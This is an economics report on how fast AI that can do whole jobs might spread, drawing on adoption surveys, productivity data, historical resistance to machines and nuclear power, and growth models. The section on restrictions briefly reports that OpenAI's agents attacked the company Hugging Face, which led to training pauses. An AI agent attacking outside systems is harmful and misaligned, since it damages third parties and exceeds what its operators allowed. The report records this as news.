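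These corrections to the level of productivity are large, but they explain little of the slowdown after 2004. The gap widened from 11.3% to 15.9% over 13 years, which adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to official growth, whereas growth in output per hour fell by about 1.5 points. The correction also raises growth before 2004, when most of the gap opened up.

Syverson notes that productivity figures can stay too low for well over a decade, so slow measured growth would not prove that AI was having no effect, though it would not be evidence of a hidden gain either. To establish a hidden gain, researchers would need separate evidence of the unmeasured investment. Brynjolfsson and Yang, for example, looked at whether stock market investors valued firms' IT at more than the price of the equipment, which would suggest that they saw value in the accompanying training and know-how.

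### Many more computers, a smaller share of income

Chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, according to Jones and Tonetti. If prices had stayed the same, computers would long ago have accounted for all income in the economy. Instead, IT's share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

An input's share of income is its price times its quantity, divided by total income. If the price of computing halves and firms use less than twice as much of it relative to total output, its share falls. This happens when the elasticity of substitution is below one, and Jones and Tonetti treat the decline in computing's share since 2000 as evidence that it is. Agriculture is an older example of a falling share. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, observe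 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy.

The fall in IT's share is smaller than a low elasticity alone would predict. At an elasticity of one half, halving the price of IT once would reduce the share from 4.3% to 3.0%. Computer prices have fallen by much more than half since 2000, although the prices of software and communication equipment fell more slowly. Either firms must have kept finding new uses for computers, or the elasticity must be closer to one than Jones and Tonetti assume. New uses would also explain why the share rose in the late 1990s, when prices were falling fastest.

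### If AI is a cheap tool, or a whole worker

Suppose AI earns 1% of national income, its uses stay the same, and the elasticity of substitution between its tasks and everything else is one half. If the number of copies rises sixfold in a year, about as fast as in the second section's central case, output rises by 0.8%. AI's share of income falls below 0.2%, and by the weak-link formula, even infinitely many more copies could add only another 0.2% to output.

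Further growth would have to come from new uses. People kept finding new uses for computers for decades, and IT capital added between 0.5 and about 1 percentage point a year to American growth from 1974 to 1999. Forecasts that treat AI similarly fall within or below that range. Jones and Tonetti cite one by Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who calculate 0.7.

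The number of people also limits how many copies of a tool are useful. An accountant who already has a spreadsheet program gains nothing from a second copy. An AI system that did the accountant's whole job would not have this limit, because each copy could do another client's books without a person to operate it.

Such a system would also take over the accountant's share of income. If AI did jobs that now earn 30% of national income, output could rise by as much as 43% by the same formula, compared with 1% for the tool. The fast growth in Hanson's model also depends on machine workers taking over labour's share of output.

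The effect on wages could also reverse as more of a job is automated. Jones argues that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise the pay of the people who do the rest, as may have happened with radiologists, but that automating all of the tasks lowers workers' pay, and he gives Uber drivers as an example.

A system that did whole jobs might also need less training and redesign, because a firm could put it in a vacant post without changing anything else. That would shorten the J-curve. But factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they changed their layout.

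Computers' share of income is one way to tell whether AI is doing whole jobs. If it is, the share should rise a long way towards the 60% that labour earns now, whereas if AI is just a cheap tool, the share should stay at a few per cent. A small rise would not be enough evidence, because a rush to build data centres could cause one by itself, and the rise in the late 1990s disappeared within a few years.

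## How far AI has been adopted by late 2026

By the spring of 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. Like most adoption statistics, this figure measures the use of AI as a tool, so it is only indirect evidence about AI labour that can be copied.

### When to start the clock

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, give three possible starting dates for AI. The breakthrough was AlexNet, an image-recognition program, in November 2012. The first usable product was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in February 2019, and the mass standard was ChatGPT, in November 2022. They date the personal computer in the same way, from the microprocessor (1971), the first mass-market machines (1977) and the IBM PC (1981). They date electricity from Edison's lamp and first power station (1879–82) or from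 the Niagara power line (1896), and the internet from its commercial opening in 1995.

The table shows how many years each technology took to reach 42%, the share of workers who used the internet at work in 2001. The other dates are interpolations between surveys.

| Technology | Reached 42% | Years from breakthrough | From first usable product | From mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, share of workers | about January 2026 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
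| Computers, share of workers | about 1991 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Internet, share of workers | 2001 | none given | 6 | none given |
| Electric motors, share of factory power | about 1915 | 33–36 | 19 | none given |

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that people have adopted AI faster than the personal computer. At work, this holds from any of three starting dates. Adoption of AI took about two-thirds as long as adoption of the computer counting from the breakthrough, half as long from the first usable product, and less than a third as long from the mass standard.

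Whether AI has spread faster than the internet depends on when the count for AI starts. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) write in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, a study of how people use Anthropic's AI model Claude, that AI reached in two years adoption rates that took the internet around five. That is true only if the count starts with ChatGPT. If it starts with GPT-2, AI took about as long as the internet, or slightly longer.

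AI took somewhere between three years, counting from ChatGPT, and seven years, counting from GPT-2, to go from a first usable product to 42% of workers. GPT-2 is an early starting point because it could continue a passage of text but was little use in an office. Developers were already selling models similar to ChatGPT for years before its release, so starting there is late. The choice of starting point also affects the lags for older technologies. For electric motors, the sixth section's 35-year lag starts with the first factory motor, and would be 22 years if it started with Niagara.

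The growth constant of the logistic curve avoids this problem, because it depends only on how fast adoption rises once it is under way. For generative AI at work, the constant has been about 0.3 a year since the summer of 2024, or 0.4 measured from that autumn, when the share dipped. It was 0.33 for the internet between 1997 and 2001, 0.10 for computers between 1984 and 1993, and 0.12 for factory motors. So AI is spreading through workplaces about as fast as the internet did and at least three times as fast as computers did. Part of the reason is that most office workers already had a computer and an internet connection, whereas factory owners had to buy motors and wiring.

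These constants assume that everyone eventually adopts the technology. Internet use at work was 42% in both 2001 and 2003, which is a good reason not to extend AI's adoption curve far beyond the latest survey.

All three dates are probably too early for copyable labour. Its first usable form would be a system that does a whole job without a person operating it, and for most jobs no such system is on sale.

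### Counting workers and counting firms

The share of employed adults aged 18 to 64 who say they use generative AI for their job rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a data series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. These figures come from a quarterly online survey that *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) first used to compare AI with earlier technologies. Including use outside work, the latest figure is 62% of adults.

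In October 2025, only one in four American workers told a Federal Reserve household survey that they used generative AI on the job, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Bick and colleagues found 41% at about the same time. This 16-point gap is probably larger than a year's growth in either survey.

The main source for firms is the U.S. Census Bureau, which asks a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which was not meant to cover simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Adoption by this measure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025.

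When the Bureau then began to ask about AI in any business function, the share jumped to 17%. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. The two series together show a 15-point rise in a year, about half of which came from the new question.

The survey's wording changed again on 19 October. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The share fell to 24.2% in the first survey with the new name and rose to 25.0% in the next, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many people.

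Willison calculates that in early October 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23% of those with fewer than five. A year earlier, the investment company Apollo had published a chart of the old series that appeared to show adoption by large firms falling. Under the new question, the share of large firms using AI rose from about 30% in February to 41% in October, so the apparent decline did not last.

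### Why the figures range from 18% to 78%

Suppose a town has nine shops with five workers each and a factory with 455 workers. Only the factory has adopted AI, and 200 of its workers use it. The town's adoption rate is then 10% if we count firms that have adopted AI, 91% if we count workers whose employer has adopted it, and 40% if we count workers who use it themselves.

Actual American figures for late 2025 vary in a similar way.

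| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI, from the Census Bureau | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | 78% |

In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) attributes most of the variation in survey estimates of AI adoption to which firms each survey samples and whether it counts firms or people. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more employ over half of all workers.

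That explanation now looks incomplete. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports the weighted figure of 32%, so weighting closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the Census Bureau's figure and the executives' figure. The rest must come from how the surveys choose and question people. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use, and that firms used to the old Census question may still report only substantial uses.

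The 32% is also too low to be consistent with the 41%. Workers who use AI for their jobs normally work for firms that use it, so the weighted share of firms should be higher than the share of workers. The Census series probably misses a lot of casual use, because some employees use AI without telling their managers and about a tenth of respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses it. This matters little for copyable labour, where casual use is the least important kind, but it makes the series a bad measure of how many people have access to AI.

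Adoption can be even higher in surveys of more selective groups. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses and found that 86% used AI. Only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Nationally, 57% of adopting firms use AI in three or fewer business functions.

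### How much of the work AI does

Adoption is one of the factors that the first section multiplied to get a saving in working hours. The survey by Bick and colleagues now gives real values for the others. In the second quarter of 2026, 39% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the past week, AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours, and users thought it had saved them the equivalent of 2.2% of all work hours, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. If AI users work average hours, this is

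39% of workers × 16% of their hours × 35% saved per assisted hour = 2.2%.

Work that takes an hour with AI would therefore take about an hour and twenty minutes without it. If every worker used AI as much as current users do, the time saved would rise only to 5.6%, so the amount each user relies on AI has much more room to grow than the share of workers who use it.

The 35% is the least reliable of these numbers because it depends on users' estimates of how many extra hours they would have needed last week without AI, chosen from ranges that run from less than one hour to more than four. However, FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* shows savings rising fairly steadily from 1.4% of hours in late 2024, which a constant bias in those estimates would not produce.

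The larger problem is that a survey of workers misses work that no worker took part in. If an insurer's AI system settles claims overnight unsupervised, that work doesn't count towards the survey's figures for hours assisted by AI or hours saved. Copyable labour could therefore become common while these figures stayed flat.

Workers use AI for a wide range of tasks, but for most tasks only a minority of them use it. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 14,000 workers, who saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and marked the ones AI regularly helps them with. More than 40% of tasks had an adoption rate above 20%, but fewer than 3% had a rate above 50%. Reading documents for technical information had the highest rate, at 61%. Nobody reported using AI to drive a truck or to collect samples from patients.

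Workers who do the same task vary widely in whether they use AI for it. Age, education and sex explain little of this variation, but experience with AI seems to matter, because people who have used it for at least six months use it for more tasks. People take up tools in this way, whereas the habits of individual workers would make little difference if an employer could hand the task over to AI completely. Privacy and the consequences of mistakes also affect use. Medical secretaries, for example, use AI at a rate of 17%, compared with the 61% predicted by a common measure of what AI can help with.

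Records of what people ask AI systems to do come closer to measuring delegation. Appel and colleagues classified conversations with Claude and found that the share in which the user handed over a complete task, with little further discussion, rose from 27% around the end of 2024 to 39% in August 2025. Part of the increase came from a change in the classifying model, but the share still rose when they repeated the analysis with the older model. Among businesses whose own software sends requests to Claude, 77% of use was automation, compared with about half among people using the chat website.

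These percentages are shares of Claude's use, not of the economy's work, and a complete task may take only two minutes. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) write in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that studies of chat records tend to sort conversations into generic activities shared by many occupations, which makes it hard to tell whose job the AI is helping with. The figures for business software are more than a year old, but they are still the most relevant to copyable labour, because software can send a million requests without people typing them.

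### Effects on output and jobs

Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, and their work shows that a large gain can shrink before it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

The weak-link formula from the fifth section can produce a gap of this size. With an elasticity of one half, 2.8 times as much coding gives 1.3 times as many releases if coding was 36% of the cost of a release and the rest went to tasks like testing and deciding what to build. This is only a rough check, because the 180% increase in coding is the top of a range and extra code is not always useful. The download figures are harder to discount. If people don't want the extra software, producing it faster adds little to the economy.

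The time savings also give an estimate of generative AI's effect on productivity across the economy. If it saved no time before ChatGPT's release, and workers turned all the time saved since then into extra output, it has added about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. That could account for most of the rise in American productivity growth, from 1.5% a year in the 2010s to 2.2% since mid-2022. But some workers will have spent the saved time on other things, and the period of faster growth starts before ChatGPT's release.

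Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, find that industries with more AI adoption have had faster productivity growth in recent years, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States. This is consistent with AI having some effect on productivity, but they don't claim that AI was the cause. The pattern may instead arise because industries such as software were both growing quickly and likely to adopt AI early. They find no clear link between an industry's AI adoption and its employment.

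Esposito and Zhang look for job losses in American data up to the first quarter of 2026. They compare industries by how much of their work language models could help with. Existing workplaces in more exposed industries lost an extra 1.1% of the industry's 2019 employment per standard deviation of exposure, but the standard error was 1.9 percentage points, so the true difference could easily be zero. In their model, an abrupt improvement in AI would have cut paid hours by 4.6%, which they think the data rule out. The same improvement spread over seven years would cut hours by at most 0.23%, too little to detect in payroll figures. The lack of detectable job losses is therefore evidence against a sudden replacement of workers, but is consistent with either slow replacement or none.

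Young workers may be an exception. Esposito and Zhang cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. A replication they cite, using other data, put the gap at 20% by August 2026. They also cite Danish records that rule out effects above 2% on earnings or hours two years after adoption. Both findings could be right if employers are hiring fewer beginners while keeping existing staff, which is also how they would probably start replacing people.

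### Signs of a change from tool to worker

Copyable labour, unlike a tool, would not be limited by the number of people available to use it. The table lists where this difference should appear.

| Indicator | What copyable labour would look like | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI running time with no person involved | Grows much faster than the number of users | No national survey measures it |
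| Use of AI within a task | Close to 100% at firms that hand the task over | No task above 70% of workers |
| Finished output compared with activity | Both rise at a similar rate | Software releases up 30%, coding up as much as 180% |
| Staff at firms that use AI | Output grows while hiring stops | 84% of AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey report no change in staff |
| Information technology's share of income | Rises far above its past range, towards labour's 60% | 3.0% in American private business |

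The time AI runs without a person is the most direct indicator, and AI companies could publish it from records they already keep. To be comparable with employment, it would have to count finished work that a customer accepted, because an agent, which carries out a series of steps on its own, can run all night and produce nothing usable. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 18% of small businesses that used AI had tried agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

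Low spending on AI doesn't necessarily mean that AI does little work. In the same survey, 73% of AI users paid nothing or less than $100 a month, but the second section's central estimate for renting a worker-equivalent was only about $1,100 a year, or $92 a month. Distinguishing firms where AI does very little from those where it does a lot cheaply would require data on their output and staffing.

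Growth in businesses without employees is similarly ambiguous. The number of these US businesses rose by 5.1% in 2024, nearly twice the average rate of the previous decade, according to Esposito and Zhang. Some owners may be using AI for work they would once have hired someone to do. But many others work part-time, and the count doesn't record whether they use AI. A better test would be whether one-person firms begin to reach sales that used to require a staff of ten.

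## Who can block copyable labour, and for how long

Most workers and firms still use AI as a tool, which puts few people out of a job. Copyable labour would give many more people a reason to resist it. They could try to block the development of AI systems, the supply of chips, power and land, or the use of AI in particular jobs.

| Target | Who could block it | Why they might | How others could get round it |
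|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Governments, courts, the few companies that train leading systems | Accidents, misuse, disputes over training data | Train the system in another country, or later with less computing |
| Chips, power and land | Countries that export chips, grid operators, local councils | Military rivalry, electricity bills, noise | Smuggle chips, build elsewhere, generate power on site |
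| Use in a job | Legislatures, licensing boards, unions | Wages, safety, legal liability | Move the work to a place or firm that the rule doesn't cover |

The second section's formula for counting copies, N = C × e / w, helps estimate what each block could achieve. Stopping all sales of new chips would freeze C, but better software would still raise e. In the central case, the number of potential workers would then double every nine months instead of every 4.5 months. Stopping development would freeze e too, but existing copies would keep running. A ban on AI in hospitals would not affect C or e, and the copies could do other work.

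Erdil and Besiroglu discuss two ways to restrict AI development. Governments could make large training runs more expensive, or courts could interpret intellectual property law broadly enough to deny developers much of their data. Training runs above about 10^27 operations need so much hardware that governments could probably police them for some time. But if training efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, a system that takes 10^27 operations today will take about 10^25 in five years. To keep blocking that system, governments would have to lower the limit a hundredfold and monitor far more companies.

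### Who resists new technology, and when they succeed

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (1998) that people who stand to lose from an invention can't defeat it in the market, so they turn to laws, guild rules or violence. They are often easier to organise than the customers who benefit, because they are a small group who each lose a great deal, while millions of customers each save a little. Their success depends largely on whether the government takes their side. Mokyr thinks competition between European states discouraged any one of them from suppressing inventions.

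Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott put more weight on legal protection. Their paper *Monopoly Rights* (1999) models an economy in which one group in each industry has the exclusive right to supply labour for the existing production method and uses that right to keep out better methods. They calculate that ending these rights in the model could roughly triple output with no additional workers or machines. The model also predicts that resistance lasts only while the state keeps competitors out.

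Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson look at rulers instead of workers in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). They argue that rulers block new technology when they fear it will weaken their hold on power. The rulers most likely to do so face little political competition but could still lose their position. Those with strong competitors risk being replaced if they hold the economy back, and those who are completely secure have no need to. A foreign threat makes blocking less attractive, because a backward country may lose a war. Russia's government, for example, promoted railways much more actively after its defeat in the Crimean War in 1856.

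Copyable labour could change what rulers have to fear. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation could end their dependence on both. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, a ruler would have less reason to block the machines if he or she controlled them, and might have more reason if a private company did.

### Machine-breaking in England

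In 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites began smashing machines that threatened their jobs. In 1812, Parliament made destroying knitting frames punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. The attacks had largely ended by 1817 and did little to slow the textile industry's mechanisation.

Farm labourers had more success against the threshing machine, which separates grain from straw. Hand threshing was their main winter work, and machines began to replace it in the 1780s. In 1830, labourers in southern and eastern England began destroying the machines, in what became known as the Captain Swing riots.

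In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested whether the machines had caused this unrest. They located the machines through newspaper advertisements for farms and farm equipment. Parishes with machines were about twice as likely to have riots as those without. Farmers might have bought more machines in places that were already troubled, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by how well their soil suited wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful. Parishes with better wheat soil tended to have both more machines and more riots. This is good evidence that the machines caused unrest, unless wheat farming led to riots for some other reason. The effect was weaker where labourers had other work available.

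Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the Swing riots delayed the spread of threshing machines in England. Many farmers gave up their machines, and hand threshing remained common in parts of the south for another decade or two. It declined as rural labour became scarcer and steam-powered threshing machines spread.

Many farmers had little to gain from the machines, which explains this success better than politics or legal protection does. Labour was cheap, and farmers paid local taxes that supported the unemployed, so replacing workers saved them less than the wages. The labourers had no exclusive right to the work, and the government hanged 19 people and transported hundreds more to Australia.

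The second section's central estimate is that replacing a desk worker with AI would cost $1,100 a year. An employer who could replace a $70,000 worker at that price would have much more to lose by giving in than farmers with threshing machines did. The threshing machine is a better precedent for AI that costs almost as much as the person it replaces.

England also tried to keep its industrial technology from other countries by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers, as Erdil and Besiroglu describe. From the 1780s, people smuggled machines, blueprints and workers out anyway, and by the 1840s Parliament had repealed the bans as futile.

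### Nuclear power

Regulators held back nuclear power in the United States for much longer. They approved no new reactors for construction for 34 years, from 1978 to 2012. Tax credits, federal loan guarantees and a licence that combined permission to build with permission to operate helped end the gap. But construction was still slow. The first reactor approved in 2012, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, did not begin commercial operation until 2023, and the project cost more than twice its original budget.

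Regulation was only part of the reason US utilities stopped applying to build reactors. They had started to cancel reactors in the mid-1970s, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, stricter rules forced costly changes to reactors already under construction. Cheap natural gas later made new reactors even less attractive. Because utilities had stopped applying, it is hard to know how many reactors a more lenient regulator would have approved.

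France had little oil or gas of its own, so the government began a large reactor programme in 1974, after oil prices soared. By about 1990, nuclear power supplied roughly three-quarters of the country's electricity. The United States could avoid building reactors for decades at a modest cost because coal and gas plants produced the same electricity. A country without copyable labour would have no such close substitute.

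| Attempt to block a technology | Length of delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Luddite attacks on textile machines, 1811–17 | Little lasting delay | Soldiers and harsh punishments |
| Riots against threshing machines, from 1830 | 10 to 20 years in parts of southern England | Scarcer labour and better machines |
| English bans on exporting machinery, 1780s–1840s | Little | Smuggling, then repeal |
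| American restrictions on nuclear power | 34 years between approvals, only partly because of regulation | Subsidies and simpler licensing |

Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI than nuclear energy, because AI could bring enormous profits and a decisive military advantage. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it, and only nine countries have them 80 years after the first test. But nuclear weapons earn no money, so governments gave up less by renouncing them than they would by renouncing copyable labour.

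### How little outside money an automated sector needs

Suppose a government couldn't stop companies from building automated factories but could cut off most of their funding. Binder has a simple model of this situation, separate from the more detailed one in the fourth section. Investors build a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it produces, while the rest of the economy contributes a fixed share of its output each year. The sector's capital grows according to

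dK/dt = g × K + f × Y.

K is the sector's capital, g is its maximum reproduction rate, Y is the output of the existing economy (which stays constant) and f is the share of that output invested in the sector. If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (f × Y / g) × (exp(g·t) − 1).

Let v be the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. The sector matches the existing economy when K reaches v × Y, and total output has then doubled. Setting K equal to v × Y and solving for time gives

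T = ln(1 + g × v / f) / g.

Binder gets about five years if investment is 13% of GDP, the share Americans now spend on structures, equipment and housing, and about 12 years if it is just 0.1%. The formula gives 4.5 and 12.5 years with v at 3, as in the first section, and g at 0.6 a year, so his parameters must be close to these. He finds a rate of roughly 0.6 for an economy with free labour and today's working hours.

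| Reproduction rate g | 13% of GDP invested | 1% invested | 0.1% invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 a year | 4.5 years | 8.7 years | 12.5 years |
| 0.3 a year | 6.9 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| 0.15 a year | 10 years | 26 years | 41 years |

Cutting the funding from 13% to 0.1%, a factor of 130, delays the sector by only eight years because most of its growth comes from its own output. If investors put in half as much, the sector is about half as large at any later date and needs one more doubling to catch up, which takes 1.2 years. The full cut is about seven halvings.

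Slowing the sector's own reproduction is more effective. Halving its growth rate, g, adds 2.4 years if investors contribute 13% of GDP and 10 years if they contribute 0.1%. A government could do this without banning anything. If every finished plant had to wait two years for a grid connection, a growth rate of 0.6 would fall to about 0.32, according to the delay equation in the fourth section.

A limit on total construction would slow the sector even more. Suppose officials allowed it to add capital worth at most 13% of GDP a year, including whatever it built from its own output. Its capital could then grow by only a fixed amount each year, and the sector would take 23 years instead of 4.5 to reach the size of the existing economy. With a limit of 1% of GDP, it would take 300 years.

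The model also leaves out any ban on the sector's trade or use of land. It assumes that the sector can buy whatever it needs in the right proportions, even when it is tiny. For the United States, 0.1% of GDP is about $30 billion a year, which would pay for little more than one advanced chip factory. A small automated sector would therefore have to buy most of its chips, metals and electricity from other firms. If a government banned those purchases or refused the sector land, the sector couldn't grow just by reinvesting its output.

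Funding also matters much more before AI can do all the work, because until then the sector can't reproduce by itself and its growth depends on investors and people's labour. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasters expected them to spend about twice that in 2026, or roughly 2.4% of American GDP. In Binder's model, spending that much on factories that could already reproduce without people would produce a doubling in about seven years, but most of the money pays for data centres. Wachter and Wachter also warn that these companies risk bankruptcy if their expected profits don't grow to match their spending, so investors could halt the expansion before any government did.

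Bans on AI in particular jobs work differently, by creating weak links. Binder argues that these wouldn't hold growth back for long, because displaced workers could move into the reserved jobs. That is reasonable for work most people can learn, but many of the jobs governments are most likely to reserve for people, such as medicine and law, already require a licence. If licensing boards didn't admit more people, these jobs could limit output almost immediately.

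Ordinary property and planning rules could also slow construction, even without any law about AI. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that today's institutions couldn't support explosive growth, and that forecasts in which growth overcomes regulation imply massive violations of property rights and a change of regime. This argument is strong for places where neighbours and courts can stop a project, but weaker for the world as a whole, because investors can build where neighbours and courts lack that power.

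### What a country gives up by abstaining

Binder thinks competition would defeat most bans. If one American state prohibited the robots, companies would build them in another. If the United States abstained and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. If the two agreed to abstain, every other country could still import or develop the technology, and the potential gains would tempt them all.

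Suppose three countries start with equal output. The first adopts copyable labour at once and follows Binder's schedule for electricity. Its output doubles in four years, doubles again in the next two, and then doubles every year. The second grows by 2% a year for two years and then follows the same schedule. The third never adopts copyable labour and keeps growing by 2% a year.

| Years since the first adoption | Immediate adopter | Adopts two years later | Never adopts |
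|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 16 | 4.2 | 1.17 |

After two years, a country with a two-year head start is only about 40% ahead, because the first doubling is so slow. By year 8, the gap approaches the fourfold difference in production that Binder says a two-year head start brings. A country that paused for two years could see what its rival was building and respond while the gap was still small. If it waited until the leader was doubling every year, each further year of delay would double the gap.

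The military consequences may matter more than the economic ones. *The Industrial Explosion* warns that a country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. Fear of a rival gaining that advantage could push governments to adopt these technologies even if they would rather wait.

One reply is that a country can accept the loss. In the example, the country that never adopts is still 17% richer after eight years, and it could buy cheap goods from the others. Keep The Future Human, an essay arguing for limits on AI, claims that more specialised AI tools could provide almost everything people want from the technology. Under its proposal, governments would cap computing to prevent superintelligence, and companies would compete to make smaller systems better. The essay may be right about medicine or education, but its proposal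 doesn't solve the security problem, because tools that need people to operate them couldn't match the output of an economy that manufactures its own workers.

Another reply is that governments can coordinate. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. They doubt that restrictions would last for decades, because detecting every developer would eventually require unprecedented surveillance. But their objection applies mainly to controls on training. An industrial economy that doubled every year would need so many power plants, mines and factories that other countries could see them from satellites. Governments could therefore monitor a limit on construction even if they couldn't find every AI system. It would be harder to persuade a country that had broken the agreement to stop while its lead was growing every year.

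### Restrictions in force by late 2026

Few existing laws stop an employer from replacing people with AI. Those that concern dismissal mostly limit how employers use software to manage workers. European Union countries have until 2 December 2026 to apply a directive that requires a person to make any decision to dismiss someone who works through an app such as Uber. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed until December 2027 its rules for high-risk AI, which cover systems used in hiring and dismissal.

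In a Beijing case that officials publicised in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a map-data collector just because it had automated his work. Such rulings protect people who already have jobs, but employers can still leave posts empty when those people retire or quit. Illinois went further for one type of work in August 2025, when it banned AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative tasks.

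Limits on power and land have caused delays, but usually only locally. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began again in 2022, and in the meantime many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin for about four years. In December 2025, the regulator reopened the grid to data centres with enough generators or batteries to match their demand. In both cases, the authorities were worried about electricity rather than jobs.

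The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, for military reasons. It has loosened those controls at times, as in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips there if the government received 25% of the revenue. According to Binder, the government also temporarily put export controls on a finished AI system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release.

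AI companies have paused their own work, so far only for weeks at a time. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Axios reported in August. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that also covered running its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. A pause on running models matters more for copyable labour than a pause in training, which leaves existing copies at work. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

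Competition can also undermine voluntary pauses. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. Seven months later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate the pace of progress.

National governments have mostly declined to impose a slowdown. Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and the accord he signed with six technology companies that month is voluntary. The British government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on the most advanced systems. The United States and China agreed in late September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but announced no limit on development, chips or automated factories.

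## Where the historical comparisons fail

Few governments are trying to slow AI down, so its pace of adoption will depend mostly on the ordinary obstacles that delayed earlier technologies. Electric motors took about 35 years to supply half of American factory power, and shipping containers took about 20 years to reach half of all countries. Copyable AI labour will face similar delays only if the same causes apply to it.

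One way to test an analogy is to list the causes of the delay in the old case and check whether each also applies to copyable labour. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the three histories.

| Cause of delay | Electricity | Containers | Computers | Copyable labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding of plant | Large: new factory layouts | Large: new cranes, ships and ports | Moderate: offices reorganised their work | Large for physical work, small for desk work |
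| Standards | Small: a factory could choose its own system | Large: six years of talks | Moderate: programs often ran on only one make of machine | Small if AI can use the same files and software as people |
| Training of users | Moderate | Small | Large | Small for the work itself, but managers must learn to delegate and check |
| Replacement of old equipment | Large: steam engines still worked | Moderate: owners had money tied up in old piers and ships | Small: machines lasted a few years | Small: wages are a running cost |
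| Organised opposition | Small | Large, with little effect on speed | Small | Probably large, because more jobs are at risk |
| Speed of improvement | Slow | Slow once the sizes were fixed | Fast | Fast, which makes copies affordable sooner but rewards waiting |

The clearest difference is in old equipment. A factory owner had already paid for the steam engine, so electricity had to cost less than just running it. An AI copy only has to cost less than almost the full cost of employing a person, because next year's wages haven't been paid yet. The main costs of replacing the employee are severance pay and the loss of what they know. By the sixth section's arithmetic, waiting for old plant to wear out could explain 10 to 17 of electricity's 35 years, so 18 to 25 years would remain without it.

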